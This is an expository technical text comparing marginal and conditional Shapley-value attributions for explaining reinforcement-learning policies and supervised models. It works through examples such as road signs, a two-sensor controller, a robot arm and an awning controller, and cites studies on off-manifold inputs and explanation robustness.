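In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (2021), Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering noted that overfitting and unintuitive explanations remained problems in Rizzo and colleagues' work. They applied SHAP to an agent that drives a simulated car along a single lane. The agent's action ranges from −1 (maximum braking) to 1 (maximum acceleration). The state has seven features: the car's speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, the next two speed limits and the distance to each.

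They plotted each feature along the route and colored it by its effect on the action. At 270 meters, for example, the output with no features known was 0.08, and the car's speed of 21.7 meters per second received a credit of −0.78, a strong push toward braking. They concluded that the method was suitable for interpreting the agent's decisions.

Liessner and colleagues recorded states from new test drives instead of testing the agent on random inputs, because random inputs might include combinations it had not been trained on. But when SHAP fills in unknown features from those recorded states, it can still create such combinations.

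This can happen with their speed-limit features. The car detects limits up to 150 meters ahead. If there is no second change of limit within that range, the simulator sets the second upcoming limit equal to the first and its distance to 150 meters. The two limits were therefore equal throughout the drive they plotted. A composite state that takes the first limit from one moment and the second from another can break this rule, which the simulator never does. Liessner and colleagues didn't test how much such inputs affected their credits, so their explanations may still be roughly right.

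Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021) used SHAP in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* to explain how features affected each action of another traffic-light agent. More recently, *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applied it to a policy that controls industrial compressed air. It uses SHAP partly to explain single decisions, and recommends this particularly for debugging and checking edge cases. Edge cases need the most care, because combining features of an unusual state with those of ordinary states is especially likely to produce a combination the network has never received.

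### Outputs that training never constrained

Training changes a network's weights to improve its outputs on the inputs it receives. Its outputs on other inputs are a by-product that depends on the network's architecture, its random starting weights and the order of the updates. Two networks that act identically in every visited state can therefore act differently in a composite state. When they do, their marginal Shapley values can differ, even though their conditional Shapley values must be the same.

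*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives an example for supervised models of a composite person who is under 16 and has a driver's license. The model's prediction for this impossible person still counts toward the coalition's value.

Policies may be slightly better off than this comparison suggests. An agent usually explores while it learns, so its training may have included many states that its final policy avoids. Training then puts some constraint on the network's output in those states, though the output may reflect early learning that later updates partly overwrote. Exploration can't help with states that are impossible in the environment. Beechey and colleagues focus on the conditional approach because, they argue, we can no longer interpret the change in a policy's output when we query it on an undefined state.

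### Hiding a feature from the explanation

The difference between real and composite inputs also makes deliberate deception possible. Slack and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this for supervised classifiers in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME, another explanation method, perturbs an input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs.

Someone who wants to deploy a biased classifier and expects an auditor to check it with LIME or SHAP could wrap the classifier in a larger model. This model uses a detector, trained on real and perturbed records, to judge whether an input is a real record or was generated by an explanation method. It returns the biased decision for inputs that look real and a harmless decision based on unrelated features for the rest.

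Slack and colleagues tested this on three datasets: COMPAS, for predicting whether defendants will reoffend; Communities and Crime, for predicting violent crime; and German Credit, for credit scoring. The biased classifiers relied on race in the first two and on gender in the third. According to *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025), LIME and SHAP both ranked the sensitive feature as most important in the original classifiers but shifted the importance to unrelated features in the disguised versions, even though both versions made almost the same decisions on real records.

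Chauhan and colleagues repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. They also varied the detector's accuracy, measured by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. LIME worked until the score reached about 0.75 and then failed sharply. SHAP began to fail at about 0.5 but got worse more gradually, and only a very accurate detector could fool it completely.

Exact conditional Shapley values would not change under this disguise if the two models agreed on every real record. But other explanation methods also depend on the model's outputs away from the data, and Wäldchen and colleagues cite successful manipulations of several, including gradient-based methods.

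These experiments used classifiers deliberately built to deceive. They show that marginal credits can be badly wrong about which features determine a model's real decisions, but they did not measure how often this happens in policies that nobody has tampered with.

### The bird's head that was not in the picture

Wäldchen and colleagues discuss an image example in which nobody meant to deceive. It comes from work by Macdonald and colleagues on a method that looks for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a classifier's answer the same when random values replace the rest. They applied the method to a picture of a bird, using four optimization procedures.

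All four produced a mask in the shape of a bird's head that was not in the original picture. The random values did not depend on the pixels that the mask preserved, so the outline of the preserved region stood out against the noise. The optimizer could therefore produce an outline that the classifier recognized as a bird.

Wäldchen and colleagues argue that filling in the missing pixels conditionally would have prevented this. If the preserved pixels were all black, a realistic filling would probably make their surroundings black too, and the outline would disappear.

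Unlike a Shapley calculation, this method searched for the mask that best preserved the classification, so it could find a strange input. A Shapley value averages over all coalitions, most of which won't produce an image that looks like a bird. The example still shows that an ordinary classifier can respond strongly to patterns created by the filling-in procedure. Those responses can also enter a Shapley average, even if no single one dominates it.

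The same weakness can affect comparisons of explanation methods. A common test hides the features that a method ranks as important and measures how much the output changes. Researchers have used such tests on image classifiers and on agents that play Atari games. The mask-optimizing method did far better than its competitors on this kind of test. Wäldchen and colleagues take this as evidence that off-manifold inputs can distort the evaluation as well as the explanation.

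### Attempts to repair the problem

Chauhan and colleagues tried to make explanations harder to fool by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP value. They report that the combined score's explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then declined gradually.

This is weak evidence of a fix. The detectors in the test were trained to recognize inputs generated by LIME or by SHAP, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would need a detector designed for the combination. They also did not check whether the combined score explains ordinary models as well as SHAP does.

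Shapley values can be negative, as they were for the left turn at the first road sign, but Chauhan and colleagues treat SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1. If LIME and SHAP both give a feature a negative score, multiplying the two gives a positive number, so the combined score no longer shows whether the feature made the action more or less likely. The products also don't generally add up to the total the features are supposed to share.

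Rozenfeld, who defends the marginal approach, regards the trouble with composite inputs as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, which analysts can often at least partly fix. For a policy, one possible remedy is to start the simulator in composite states and continue training there. This could work for states that are possible but rarely visited, although the extra training might also change the policy being explained. For a sign or a board position that can't exist, the environment has no rewards from which the network could learn a correct action.

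## How the choice changes the attributions

The conditional and marginal approaches can divide the same total credit differently. For the road signs, the marginal division depends on two states that the vehicle never visits.

### Two signs the vehicle never sees

The vehicle visits (right, 10) and (left, 2) equally often, and we want to explain why it turns right at (right, 10). Beechey and colleagues calculated a conditional credit of 0.25 for each feature. The marginal calculation below is our own.

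Mixing the readings from the two signs produces two composite states, (right, 2) and (left, 10). Let *p* be the network's probability of turning right at (right, 2), and let *q* be its probability of turning right at (left, 10). The coalition values are:

- With both features known, the network receives (right, 10), so the value is 1.
- With only the direction known, half the draws give (right, 10) and half give (right, 2), so the value is (1 + *p*)/2.
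- With only the distance known, half the draws give (right, 10) and half give (left, 10), so the value is (1 + *q*)/2.
- With neither known, the value is 0.5.

Direction gains *p*/2 when it comes first and (1 − *q*)/2 when it comes second. Averaging these, and doing the same for distance, gives

$$\phi_{\text{direction}}=\frac{1+p-q}{4},\qquad \phi_{\text{distance}}=\frac{1+q-p}{4}.$$

The table shows the marginal credits for six networks that all turn the correct way at both real signs.

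| Network | *p* | *q* | Credit to direction | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the arrow | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Follows the distance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Turns right if it reads a right arrow or 10 miles | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Turns right only if it reads both | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| No simple rule | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.325 | 0.175 |
| No simple rule, other starting weights | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

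The conditional credits are 0.25 and 0.25 in every row, because the calculation never uses *p* or *q*.

The marginal credits distinguish the network that follows the arrow from the one that follows the distance, which an observer couldn't do by watching the vehicle drive. In the last two rows, though, *p* and *q* are by-products of training, so a second training run could reverse the ranking of the features without changing the vehicle's behavior on its route.

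The marginal credits also depend only on the difference between *p* and *q*. A network that needs just one of the two readings to turn right therefore gets the same credits as a network that needs both. We would learn more about the network's rule by running it on the two composite states than by looking at the credits.

### The states in the average

Both approaches average over the states the agent visits, so the credits also depend on how often it visits each one. Suppose that eight of every nine trips end after the first turn and the ninth continues to the second sign. Nine trips then include nine visits to (right, 10) and one to (left, 2), so the vehicle spends 90% of its steps at the first sign.

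With neither feature known, the probability of a right turn is now 0.9. Either feature alone still identifies the state, so each conditional credit falls from 0.25 to 0.05. The marginal credits become 0.05(1 + *p* − *q*) for direction and 0.05(1 + *q* − *p*) for distance, and each can range from 0 to 0.1.

The credits for the left turn at the second sign change in the opposite direction. Left turns now make up only 10% of all steps, so the total credit to divide is 0.9. Each conditional credit therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.45, even though the network and the signs are the same as before.

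A feature that influences an action can therefore receive little credit for it because the action is common. Changing the frequencies can also change each feature's share of the total, as it did in the grid with two starting squares.

An analyst sets these weights by choosing the background data for a marginal calculation. If the road-sign background contained only (right, 10), both features would get zero credit for the right turn, because there would be no difference to explain.

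### A controller with two sensors

A linear policy shows the same contrast for continuous actions. Suppose that a controller reads two sensors and applies an expected torque of

$$\mu(x)=b_1x_1+b_2x_2.$$

Suppose also that, over the states the controller visits, each reading has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two readings are jointly Gaussian with correlation *r*. In a real system, changing *b*<sub>1</sub> or *b*<sub>2</sub> could change this distribution, but here we hold it fixed.

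In the marginal calculation, an unknown reading averages to 0 whatever the other sensor shows. The coalition value is *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> when only the first reading is known and *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> when only the second is known. Adding the first reading changes the value by *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> whether it is added first or second, so the first sensor's credit is *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>.

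In the conditional calculation, the known reading provides information about the unknown one. If we know only *x*<sub>1</sub>, the average value of the second reading is *rx*<sub>1</sub>, so the coalition's value is *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*rx*<sub>1</sub>. If we know only *x*<sub>2</sub>, it is *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*rx*<sub>2</sub>. The first sensor's average gain is then

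$$\phi_1=b_1x_1+\frac{r}{2}\,(b_2x_1-b_1x_2),$$

and the second sensor's credit is the same expression with the indices swapped. Rozenfeld gives this formula for a supervised linear model. He specifies only the means, variances and correlation, but the formula also needs the average of one reading to change in proportion to the other, which the Gaussian assumption guarantees.

The table applies the two formulas with *r* = 0.8. The numbers are again this reference's own arithmetic.

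| *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> | Expected torque | Marginal credits | Conditional credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1.4, −0.4 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | −0.4, 0.4 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, −0.2 | 1, 1 | 0.8 | 1, −0.2 | 0.52, 0.28 |
| 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, −1 | 0.2, −0.2 |

The controller in the first three rows ignores the second sensor, so that sensor's marginal credit is always zero. In the top row, the conditional approach gives it 0.4. If we know only that the second sensor reads 1, the first sensor probably reads high too, and we expect a torque of 0.8. The second sensor therefore gets a credit of 0.8 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, which average to 0.4.

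Conditional values share credit between the correlated sensors in the top row, as they are often said to do, but not in the second row. There the readings have opposite signs, which is unusual when their correlation is 0.8. Given only the second sensor's reading of −1, the expected torque is −0.8, but the controller applies +1. The second sensor therefore gets negative credit, and the first gets credit for more than the entire torque.

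In the fifth row, the credit changes sign. The controller slightly reduces the torque when the second reading rises, so the marginal credit is −0.2. But a high second reading usually comes with a high first reading, which increases the torque by much more, so the conditional credit is +0.28.

Conditional credits depend on how knowing a feature's value changes the output we expect from the policy, including through what that value implies about other features. Marginal credits depend on how the output changes when we alter the feature and hold the others fixed. For a linear policy, we can calculate the marginal credits from the coefficients. For a network, they also depend on its responses to composite states.

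Chen and colleagues show a similar pattern in a supervised linear model with three features, two of them highly correlated. When the model used only one of the correlated pair, both features still got equal conditional credit. This matches the two-sensor formula, which gives 0.5 to each sensor in the top row as *r* approaches 1. Researchers disagree about whether a feature that the model ignores should get any credit.

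### Correlation alone does not determine the gap

In the two-sensor example, the first sensor's conditional credit minus its marginal credit is (*r*/2)(*b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>). The second sensor's difference has the same size and the opposite sign. The table gives the average size of this difference, calculated for this reference, over the states the controller visits.

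| *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 1, 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

If the controller gives the two sensors the same coefficient, the gap between the marginal and conditional attributions is largest at a correlation of about 0.67, then shrinks to zero as the correlation approaches 1. At perfect correlation, the marginal approach already gives the sensors equal credit, so the conditional approach has no credit to redistribute.

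The gap is largest when the coefficients have opposite signs. With a correlation of 1, this controller's two inputs always cancel, so it never applies torque and each conditional credit is zero. The marginal approach still gives the sensors equal and opposite credits, because changing only one input would produce a torque.

High correlation between features is a reason to check both approaches, but it doesn't guarantee that their attributions will differ. The check is harder with a neural policy because we usually don't know how the network weighs two features that always move together.

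### A robot arm and a lever

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares the two kinds of attribution on a trained policy that controls a robot arm. The arm moves a lever from a random starting angle to a random target angle.

The policy takes eight features as input: three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four outputs move the three joints and open or close the gripper. Remman and colleagues trained the policy in two simulators and then ran 15 test episodes on the real arm. They explained three moments, when the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever, and used the episodes without any of these moments as background data.

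They used KernelSHAP for the marginal credits and compared it with causal SHAP. Causal SHAP differs from the conditional approach in that the analyst puts the features in a causal order, and a known feature can change the values drawn only for features at the same level or later. The order here was the target angle, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's current angle.

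The two-sensor example shows what this does to the credits. Suppose that *x*<sub>1</sub> influences *x*<sub>2</sub> and nothing influences both. Knowing *x*<sub>1</sub> changes our estimate of *x*<sub>2</sub>, but setting *x*<sub>2</sub> tells us nothing about *x*<sub>1</sub>. The same steps as before give

$$\phi_1=b_1x_1+\frac{r}{2}\,b_2x_1,\qquad \phi_2=b_2x_2-\frac{r}{2}\,b_2x_1.$$

If the controller uses only the second sensor (*b*<sub>1</sub> = 0, *b*<sub>2</sub> = 1), with *r* = 0.8 and both readings equal to 1, the first sensor gets a credit of 0.4 and the second gets 0.6. If it uses only the first sensor, the credits are 1 and 0. So credit can move from a later feature to an earlier one, but not the other way around. Conditional values would move credit in both directions.

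Remman and colleagues found broadly this pattern. The joint angles and the two distances contain much of the same information about the arm's position. KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the distances, and causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles, which come earlier in the order. The contrast was clearest when the arm pulled the lever, when the distances received over half of the total KernelSHAP credit, ignoring signs, for three of the four actions. There were exceptions at the moment of grasping, when one joint angle received about the same credit under both methods.

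The target angle received roughly the same credit under both methods at all three moments. We would expect this because the experimenters chose the angle at random and it has no causal connection to the other features.

Remman and colleagues concluded that causal SHAP can agree better with human intuition, but this is their own judgment, as they did not test the explanations on users. They argued that the joint angles should rank highly because three of the four actions control the joints. They also found it curious that causal SHAP gave the lever's current angle the lowest credit overall at the moment of grasping, although grasping requires information about where the lever is. They thought some of its credit had probably gone to features earlier in the order.

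The software also required them to include causal links that they knew or suspected were false, such as an effect of the joint angles on the gripper opening. The experiment shows that the two methods can rank a real controller's features differently, but it can't show which ranking is better, because it covers only three moments from one policy and has no known correct answer.

### Simulations where the conditional values are known

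Larger comparisons come from supervised learning. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) used simulated data so that they could calculate the exact conditional credits and measure each method's error against them.

In their smaller experiments, Aas and colleagues used three features that followed a Gaussian distribution, a skewed distribution with many extreme values, or a mixture of two clusters. The models were either linear or built from step functions. They compared KernelSHAP with several methods that estimate the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. For each setup, they explained 1,000 test cases and recorded the average absolute error in the attributions.

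For the linear model with Gaussian features, KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent. Once the correlation exceeded 0.05, all the other methods were more accurate.

They then used ten features. The table shows the errors for a model built from step functions and skewed features with many extreme values.

| Method | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
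| Gaussian estimate | 0.377 |
| Average over similar cases | 0.307 |
| Similar cases for small coalitions, Gaussian for large ones | 0.199 |

TreeSHAP, the SHAP method for decision trees, did no better than KernelSHAP here, although Chen and colleagues classify one version of it as conditional. Similarly, in Frye and colleagues' drug survey data, that version's credits roughly followed the marginal ones.

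Aas and colleagues defined the true credits as the conditional ones, so most of KernelSHAP's error probably comes from the difference between conditional and marginal credits rather than from calculating the marginal credits badly. Someone who took the marginal credits as correct could run the same simulations and report large errors for the conditional methods. The results show that, at least with ten features, the choice of definition can matter far more than the error in estimating conditional values.

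Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions. KernelSHAP's credits were similar to those from their combined method for two features that were almost independent of the rest, but very different for two strongly dependent features.

They then sorted the features into 12 groups of related features and added up the credits in each. For one customer, the combined method ranked one group as the strongest reason for a higher probability of default, while KernelSHAP ranked the same group as the strongest reason for a lower one. A bank that relied on these explanations could give the customer opposite advice depending on the method. Nobody knows the exact conditional credits for these data, so part of the disagreement may come from estimation error.

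### Averages over a whole dataset

Frye and colleagues mostly compared averages over many cases. The credits for one fixed output average to zero, so they used the credit for the correct label of each case. These averages add up to the part of the model's accuracy that depends on its features. The closest equivalent for a policy is the average credit for the action the agent takes. For the road signs with equal visits, this average is 0.25 for each feature under the conditional approach.

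In their earlier work on asymmetric Shapley values, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The marginal approach gave marital status more credit than the relationship feature, which has values such as "husband". The two features are so closely correlated that the conditional approach gave them equal credit.

In the 2020 study, Frye and colleagues used the same task to train a network on 13 features, including sex. To discourage it from responding directly to sex, they then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when they switched only the recorded sex. The revised network made the same prediction as the original for more than 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. Its average marginal credit for sex was zero, but its conditional credits were similar to the original network's.

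This is possible because other features can reveal a person's sex. If sex can be calculated exactly from them, we can substitute that calculation wherever a model uses sex. The new model gives the same output for every real person but doesn't use sex directly. Unlike the disguised classifiers that Slack and colleagues built, it needs no detector for artificial inputs.

Marginal averages can also be negative, even for a feature that helps predict the correct label. Frye and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data that they liken to the severity of a disease, the intensity of its treatment and whether the patient dies. Among equally sick patients, stronger treatment slightly reduces the risk of death. But sicker patients tend to get stronger treatment, so patients who get it die more often overall.

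The marginal approach emphasizes the direct effect of treatment, which lowers the predicted risk for many patients who died, so the average credit for treatment is negative. Under the conditional approach, strong treatment counts as a sign of serious illness, and the average credit is positive. The same reversal occurred for a single state of the controller with coefficients of 1 and −0.2.

Frye and colleagues found a similar result with a real dataset. They trained a network to classify abalone, a type of shellfish, as older or younger than the median age. The features included four weights and three lengths, which were tightly correlated. One feature had a large negative average attribution under the marginal method, whereas all the averages were positive under the conditional method. A negative average is a problem if we want to know how much each feature contributes to accuracy, but it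 is less surprising if we only want to know how the network responds when that input changes.

### Explaining why a case is unusual

Frye and colleagues also built a test with a known explanation. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, every feature was a noisy copy of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. A model trained to find the outliers identified all of them correctly.

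These cases are outliers because their first five features don't match the rest. Frye and colleagues therefore counted an explanation as wrong unless those features received the five largest credits. They knew how the data had been generated, so they could sample from the exact distributions for both approaches instead of estimating the correlations.

The share of marginal explanations that were wrong rose from a quarter with very little noise to two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong much less often at every noise level. In one example, the marginal method gave the seventh feature more credit than three of the five features that made the case unusual.

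The composite inputs caused these errors. When all the features in a coalition match each other, the remaining features may come from a case with the opposite hidden value. The composite then has some features near 0 and others near 1, so the model often classifies it as an outlier. As a result, the probability of an outlier is already high before any of the first five features is known.

Although Frye and colleagues describe this as uncontrolled behavior away from the data, the model's outputs seem reasonable, since a composite with mismatched features is unusual. The test suggests that marginal credits can mislead even when a model's outputs on composite inputs are sensible. It also favors the conditional approach, because the correct explanation concerns a broken correlation, and the marginal approach breaks correlations for every case. For a policy, the closest parallel is an emergency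 stop that triggers when two sensors disagree. Mixing readings from different moments could trigger the stop even if the sensors had agreed at each of those moments.

Frye and colleagues' last comparison used a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The conditional credits were concentrated on the pen strokes and a few important blank areas, while the marginal credits were weaker and more spread out. They traced the difference to the size of the coalitions. Under the marginal approach, pixels produced large gains mainly when most of the image was already known, because otherwise the composite didn't look enough like a digit for the network to recognize it. The conditional approach needed far fewer known pixels to produce large gains.

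## Whether a feature the policy ignores may receive credit

In an invented example, a controller lowers a shop's awning when a rain sensor reads wet and raises it when the sensor reads dry. The state also contains the controller's previous command, but the controller doesn't use it. The sensor reads wet half the time, and its reading changes on 10% of steps. The previous command therefore matches the current reading in 90% of the states the controller visits.

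Suppose the sensor reads wet, the previous command was to lower the awning, and the controller gives the same command again. The table shows the probability of lowering for each coalition and the resulting credits.

| Approach | Both known | Reading only | Previous command only | Neither known | Credit to reading | Credit to previous command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
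| Conditional | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Because the weather sometimes changes, the controller visits all four combinations of reading and previous command. The marginal calculation therefore includes no impossible composite states. Whether the previous command should get a credit of 0.2 or zero still depends on what nullity means.

### Two meanings of nullity

Shapley's axiom guarantees a feature zero credit only when all of the feature's gains in *v* are zero. Both rows of the table satisfy it. In the conditional row, knowing the previous command raises the probability of lowering from 0.5 to 0.9, so the axiom doesn't require that the previous command get zero credit.

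Sundararajan and Najmi apply the condition to the model instead. They call a feature a dummy if changing its value never changes the output, whatever values the other features have, and they require every dummy to get zero credit. Marginal values always meet this requirement, because copying a dummy's value into a composite state never changes the policy's output, so all its gains are zero. Conditional values can violate it, as they do for the awning.

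On the other reading, a feature should get zero only if its value never adds information about the action. Frye and colleagues' paper on asymmetric Shapley values describes nullity as a guarantee for a feature that is "completely disconnected from the model's output". The previous command has no connection to the output inside the network but has a strong statistical connection to it, so this wording could support either reading.

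*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* proposes a weaker requirement, under which a feature must get zero if neither the model's output nor the probability density of the inputs depends on it. For the awning, the density condition fails because a wet reading is nine times as likely to follow a command to lower as a command to raise. The requirement would guarantee a zero for very few state features, because every value of the feature would have to be equally likely whatever the other features were.

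### The case for crediting only what the network uses

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a causal argument for marginal values. It distinguishes a feature of the world from the number a program receives as input. The two are normally equal, but we can imagine changing the input while leaving the world alone. The program's output depends only on its inputs, so to find out what an input contributes, we should set it ourselves and see how the output changes.

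Setting an input is different from observing it. If we observe that the previous command was to lower the awning, we learn that it was probably raining a step ago and is probably still raining. If we write "lower" into the network's second input slot, the sensor reading stays as it was. Judea Pearl's theory of causality marks this difference with the operator *do*, which means that we set a variable from outside. When we set the inputs in *C*, the others keep their usual joint distribution, so

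$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S,a)\mid do(S_C=s_C)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(s_C,S_{\bar C},a)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal characteristic function. We can use it without knowing how the features affect each other in the world, because the only causal relation involved is between the program's inputs and its output.

Janzing and colleagues therefore think that the original SHAP paper's software computes the correct quantity, the marginal averages, and that its theory is wrong to treat them as an approximation of the conditional averages. They argue that attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages better, such as the work of Aas and colleagues, make it worse.

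Their smallest example is a function of two binary features that always have the same value. The function returns the first feature, yet the second gets a conditional credit of 0.25 or −0.25. The road-sign network that follows the arrow is the same kind of case. Janzing and colleagues accept that Shapley's axiom still holds for *v*, but say we care about whether the original function depends on the feature.

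They also ran experiments with linear models, in which they took the correct credit for a feature to be its coefficient times its difference from its average. Some used simulated Gaussian data with three or ten features. Another used 10,299 smartphone recordings of people's movements, from which they repeatedly picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. Marginal credits had smaller errors than conditional credits in every experiment. But for a linear model, the credit they took as correct is the marginal Shapley value. Aas and colleagues ran similar experiments but took the conditional credits as correct, so we can't use either set of results to choose between the definitions.

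### Audits and misleading credits

Sundararajan and Najmi give a practical reason to assign zero credit to features the model ignores. Suppose a rule forbids the use of some feature, and the model does not use it. An auditor who sees a large conditional credit for that feature could wrongly conclude that the model violates the rule.

They trained a linear model of diabetes progression on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, yet the other seven also received conditional credit. Some of this credit may have come from the difficulty of matching patients in a small dataset, but correlation alone would be enough to give unused features credit.

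Conditional credits can also be misleading about the direction of an effect. In another of their examples, the output is 100*x* + *y*, and the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising *y* from 0 to 1 while *x* stays at 1 increases the output by 1, but the conditional credit for *y* falls from 16.1 to −7.9. The credit falls because *x* is always 1 when *y* = 0, which makes the output large, but *x* can be 0 when *y* = 1.

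Sundararajan and Najmi also say that conditional values violate linearity, but this complaint reduces to the one about nullity. They add a function that depends only on *y* to one that depends only on *x*. At the point they explain, *y* gets a credit of 22.5 from the first function, zero from the second and 13.25 from their sum. However, they calculated the first two credits as if each function had only one feature. If we list both features for both functions, *y* gets 11.25 from the first and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25 as linearity requires.

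"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" favors a single baseline and proves a uniqueness result for it. The proof requires linearity, symmetry and nullity, which means that a feature the model ignores gets no credit. It also requires that changing a feature's units leave the credits unchanged, and that raising a feature never lower its credit if the output never falls as that feature rises. Apart from some technical conditions, only Shapley values with a single baseline satisfy all five requirements. Marginal values, which average over many baselines, still satisfy nullity and linearity. The proof won't persuade someone who thinks an unused feature can deserve credit, because it assumes nullity.

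### Does conditioning mistake correlation for causation?

Rozenfeld makes a stronger accusation, that the conditional approach assumes causation wherever it finds correlation. With two features, he considers one causal model in which feature 1 influences feature 2 and another in which the influence runs the other way. In the first model, he gives feature 1 the credits

$$\phi_1=v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset),\qquad \phi_2=v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\}),$$

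and in the second he reverses the order. The average of the two sets of credits equals the conditional Shapley values. He concludes that the conditional approach invents causal effects in both directions and then averages them.

The equality follows from the definition of a Shapley value, which averages a feature's gains over both orders, so it holds for any *v*, including the marginal one. Rozenfeld's conclusion also depends on reading conditional credits as causal effects. If we read the awning's 0.2 as a statement about prediction, it doesn't imply that the previous command influences the weather or the network.

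### The case for crediting information

The best argument for the conditional approach starts from what a partial-information prediction should be. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, argue that such predictions should obey the rules of probability. Suppose that an observer knows the features in *C* and is about to learn feature *i*. The observer's current probability for the action should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold afterward:

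$$v(s_C)=\sum_u p^{\pi}(u\mid s_C)\,v(s_C,u).$$

Here *u* runs over the possible values of feature *i*. When all the features are known, *v* equals the policy's output. If we start there and remove one feature at a time, we get the conditional average for every coalition.

Marginal values break this rule. For someone who knows only that the previous command was to lower the awning, the marginal probability of lowering it now is 0.5. But if they then look at the sensor, it will read wet 90% of the time, and whenever it does, they will be certain that the awning is about to come down, so their probability should have been 0.9 before they looked.

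Janzing and colleagues could reply that a marginal value is meant to give the average output after we overwrite some inputs, not a prediction from evidence. This seems right, so the two sides are calculating correct answers to different questions. An observer can learn a lot about the action from the awning's previous command, even though that command has no effect on the network.

Another reason to prefer conditional values, given by Frye and colleagues (2020), is that they depend only on how a model behaves on real data. When they retrained a network on census data, its marginal credit for sex fell to zero but its predictions hardly changed. An auditor who relied on that zero could miss decisions that still differed between men and women because of other features.

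So neither credit is sufficient for an audit. The network may ignore a feature that has a large conditional credit, and its decisions may still be related to a feature whose marginal credit is zero.

Beechey and colleagues defend conditional values for policies in two ways. First, they object to querying a policy on undefined states. This objection is serious for the road signs but does not apply to the awning, where every composite state occurs.

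Their second defense is that trained networks seldom ignore an input completely. Even if that is true, much the same objection applies to a feature that the network uses only slightly. Take the two-sensor controller from the previous section, with coefficients of 1 and 0.01, a correlation of 0.8 and both readings equal to 1. The second sensor adds only 0.01 to the torque, but its conditional credit is 0.406, or about 40% of the total.

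### When "ignores" describes behavior

A policy's behavior can sometimes show whether it ignores a feature, but sometimes this is only a fact about how the network computes its output. The awning controller visits states with the same sensor reading but different previous commands, and it acts the same way in both, so long enough observation could show that the previous command makes no difference.

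The arrow and the distance on the road signs never vary separately on the vehicle's route, so nobody could discover whether the network ignores one of them. We can still say that a network that follows the arrow ignores the distance, but that is a prediction about how it would respond to unfamiliar signs.

The objection to crediting ignored features is strongest when the features are correlated but still vary separately. Then the policy's behavior in visited states shows that the ignored feature has no effect, and the marginal calculation may need few inputs from outside the data. When one feature determines another, a zero attribution depends on policy outputs that training may never have constrained.

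### What the explanation is for

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the purpose. Rozenfeld summarizes their position as using marginal values to explain the model and conditional values to explore relationships in the data. In the paper's two practical examples, marginal values worked better for credit risk and conditional values worked better for biological discovery.

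The first purpose of attribution for a policy is usually debugging. An engineer might worry that the awning controller just repeats its last command. Repeating it would be right 90% of the time, so the fault could go unnoticed until the weather changed. The marginal credit for the previous command is 0 for the actual controller and would be 0.5 for one that copies. The conditional credits are 0.2 and 0.3 respectively, which would make the two controllers hard to tell apart.

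The second purpose is to describe which information predicts the agent's actions. A conditional value shows someone who can see the command log but not the sensor that the log is useful. But the policy partly generates the data that its explanation is "true to". The awning's previous command predicts the next one only because the controller followed the weather a step earlier. If the controller had often given random commands, the log would be less informative, even if the network's response to rain were the same.

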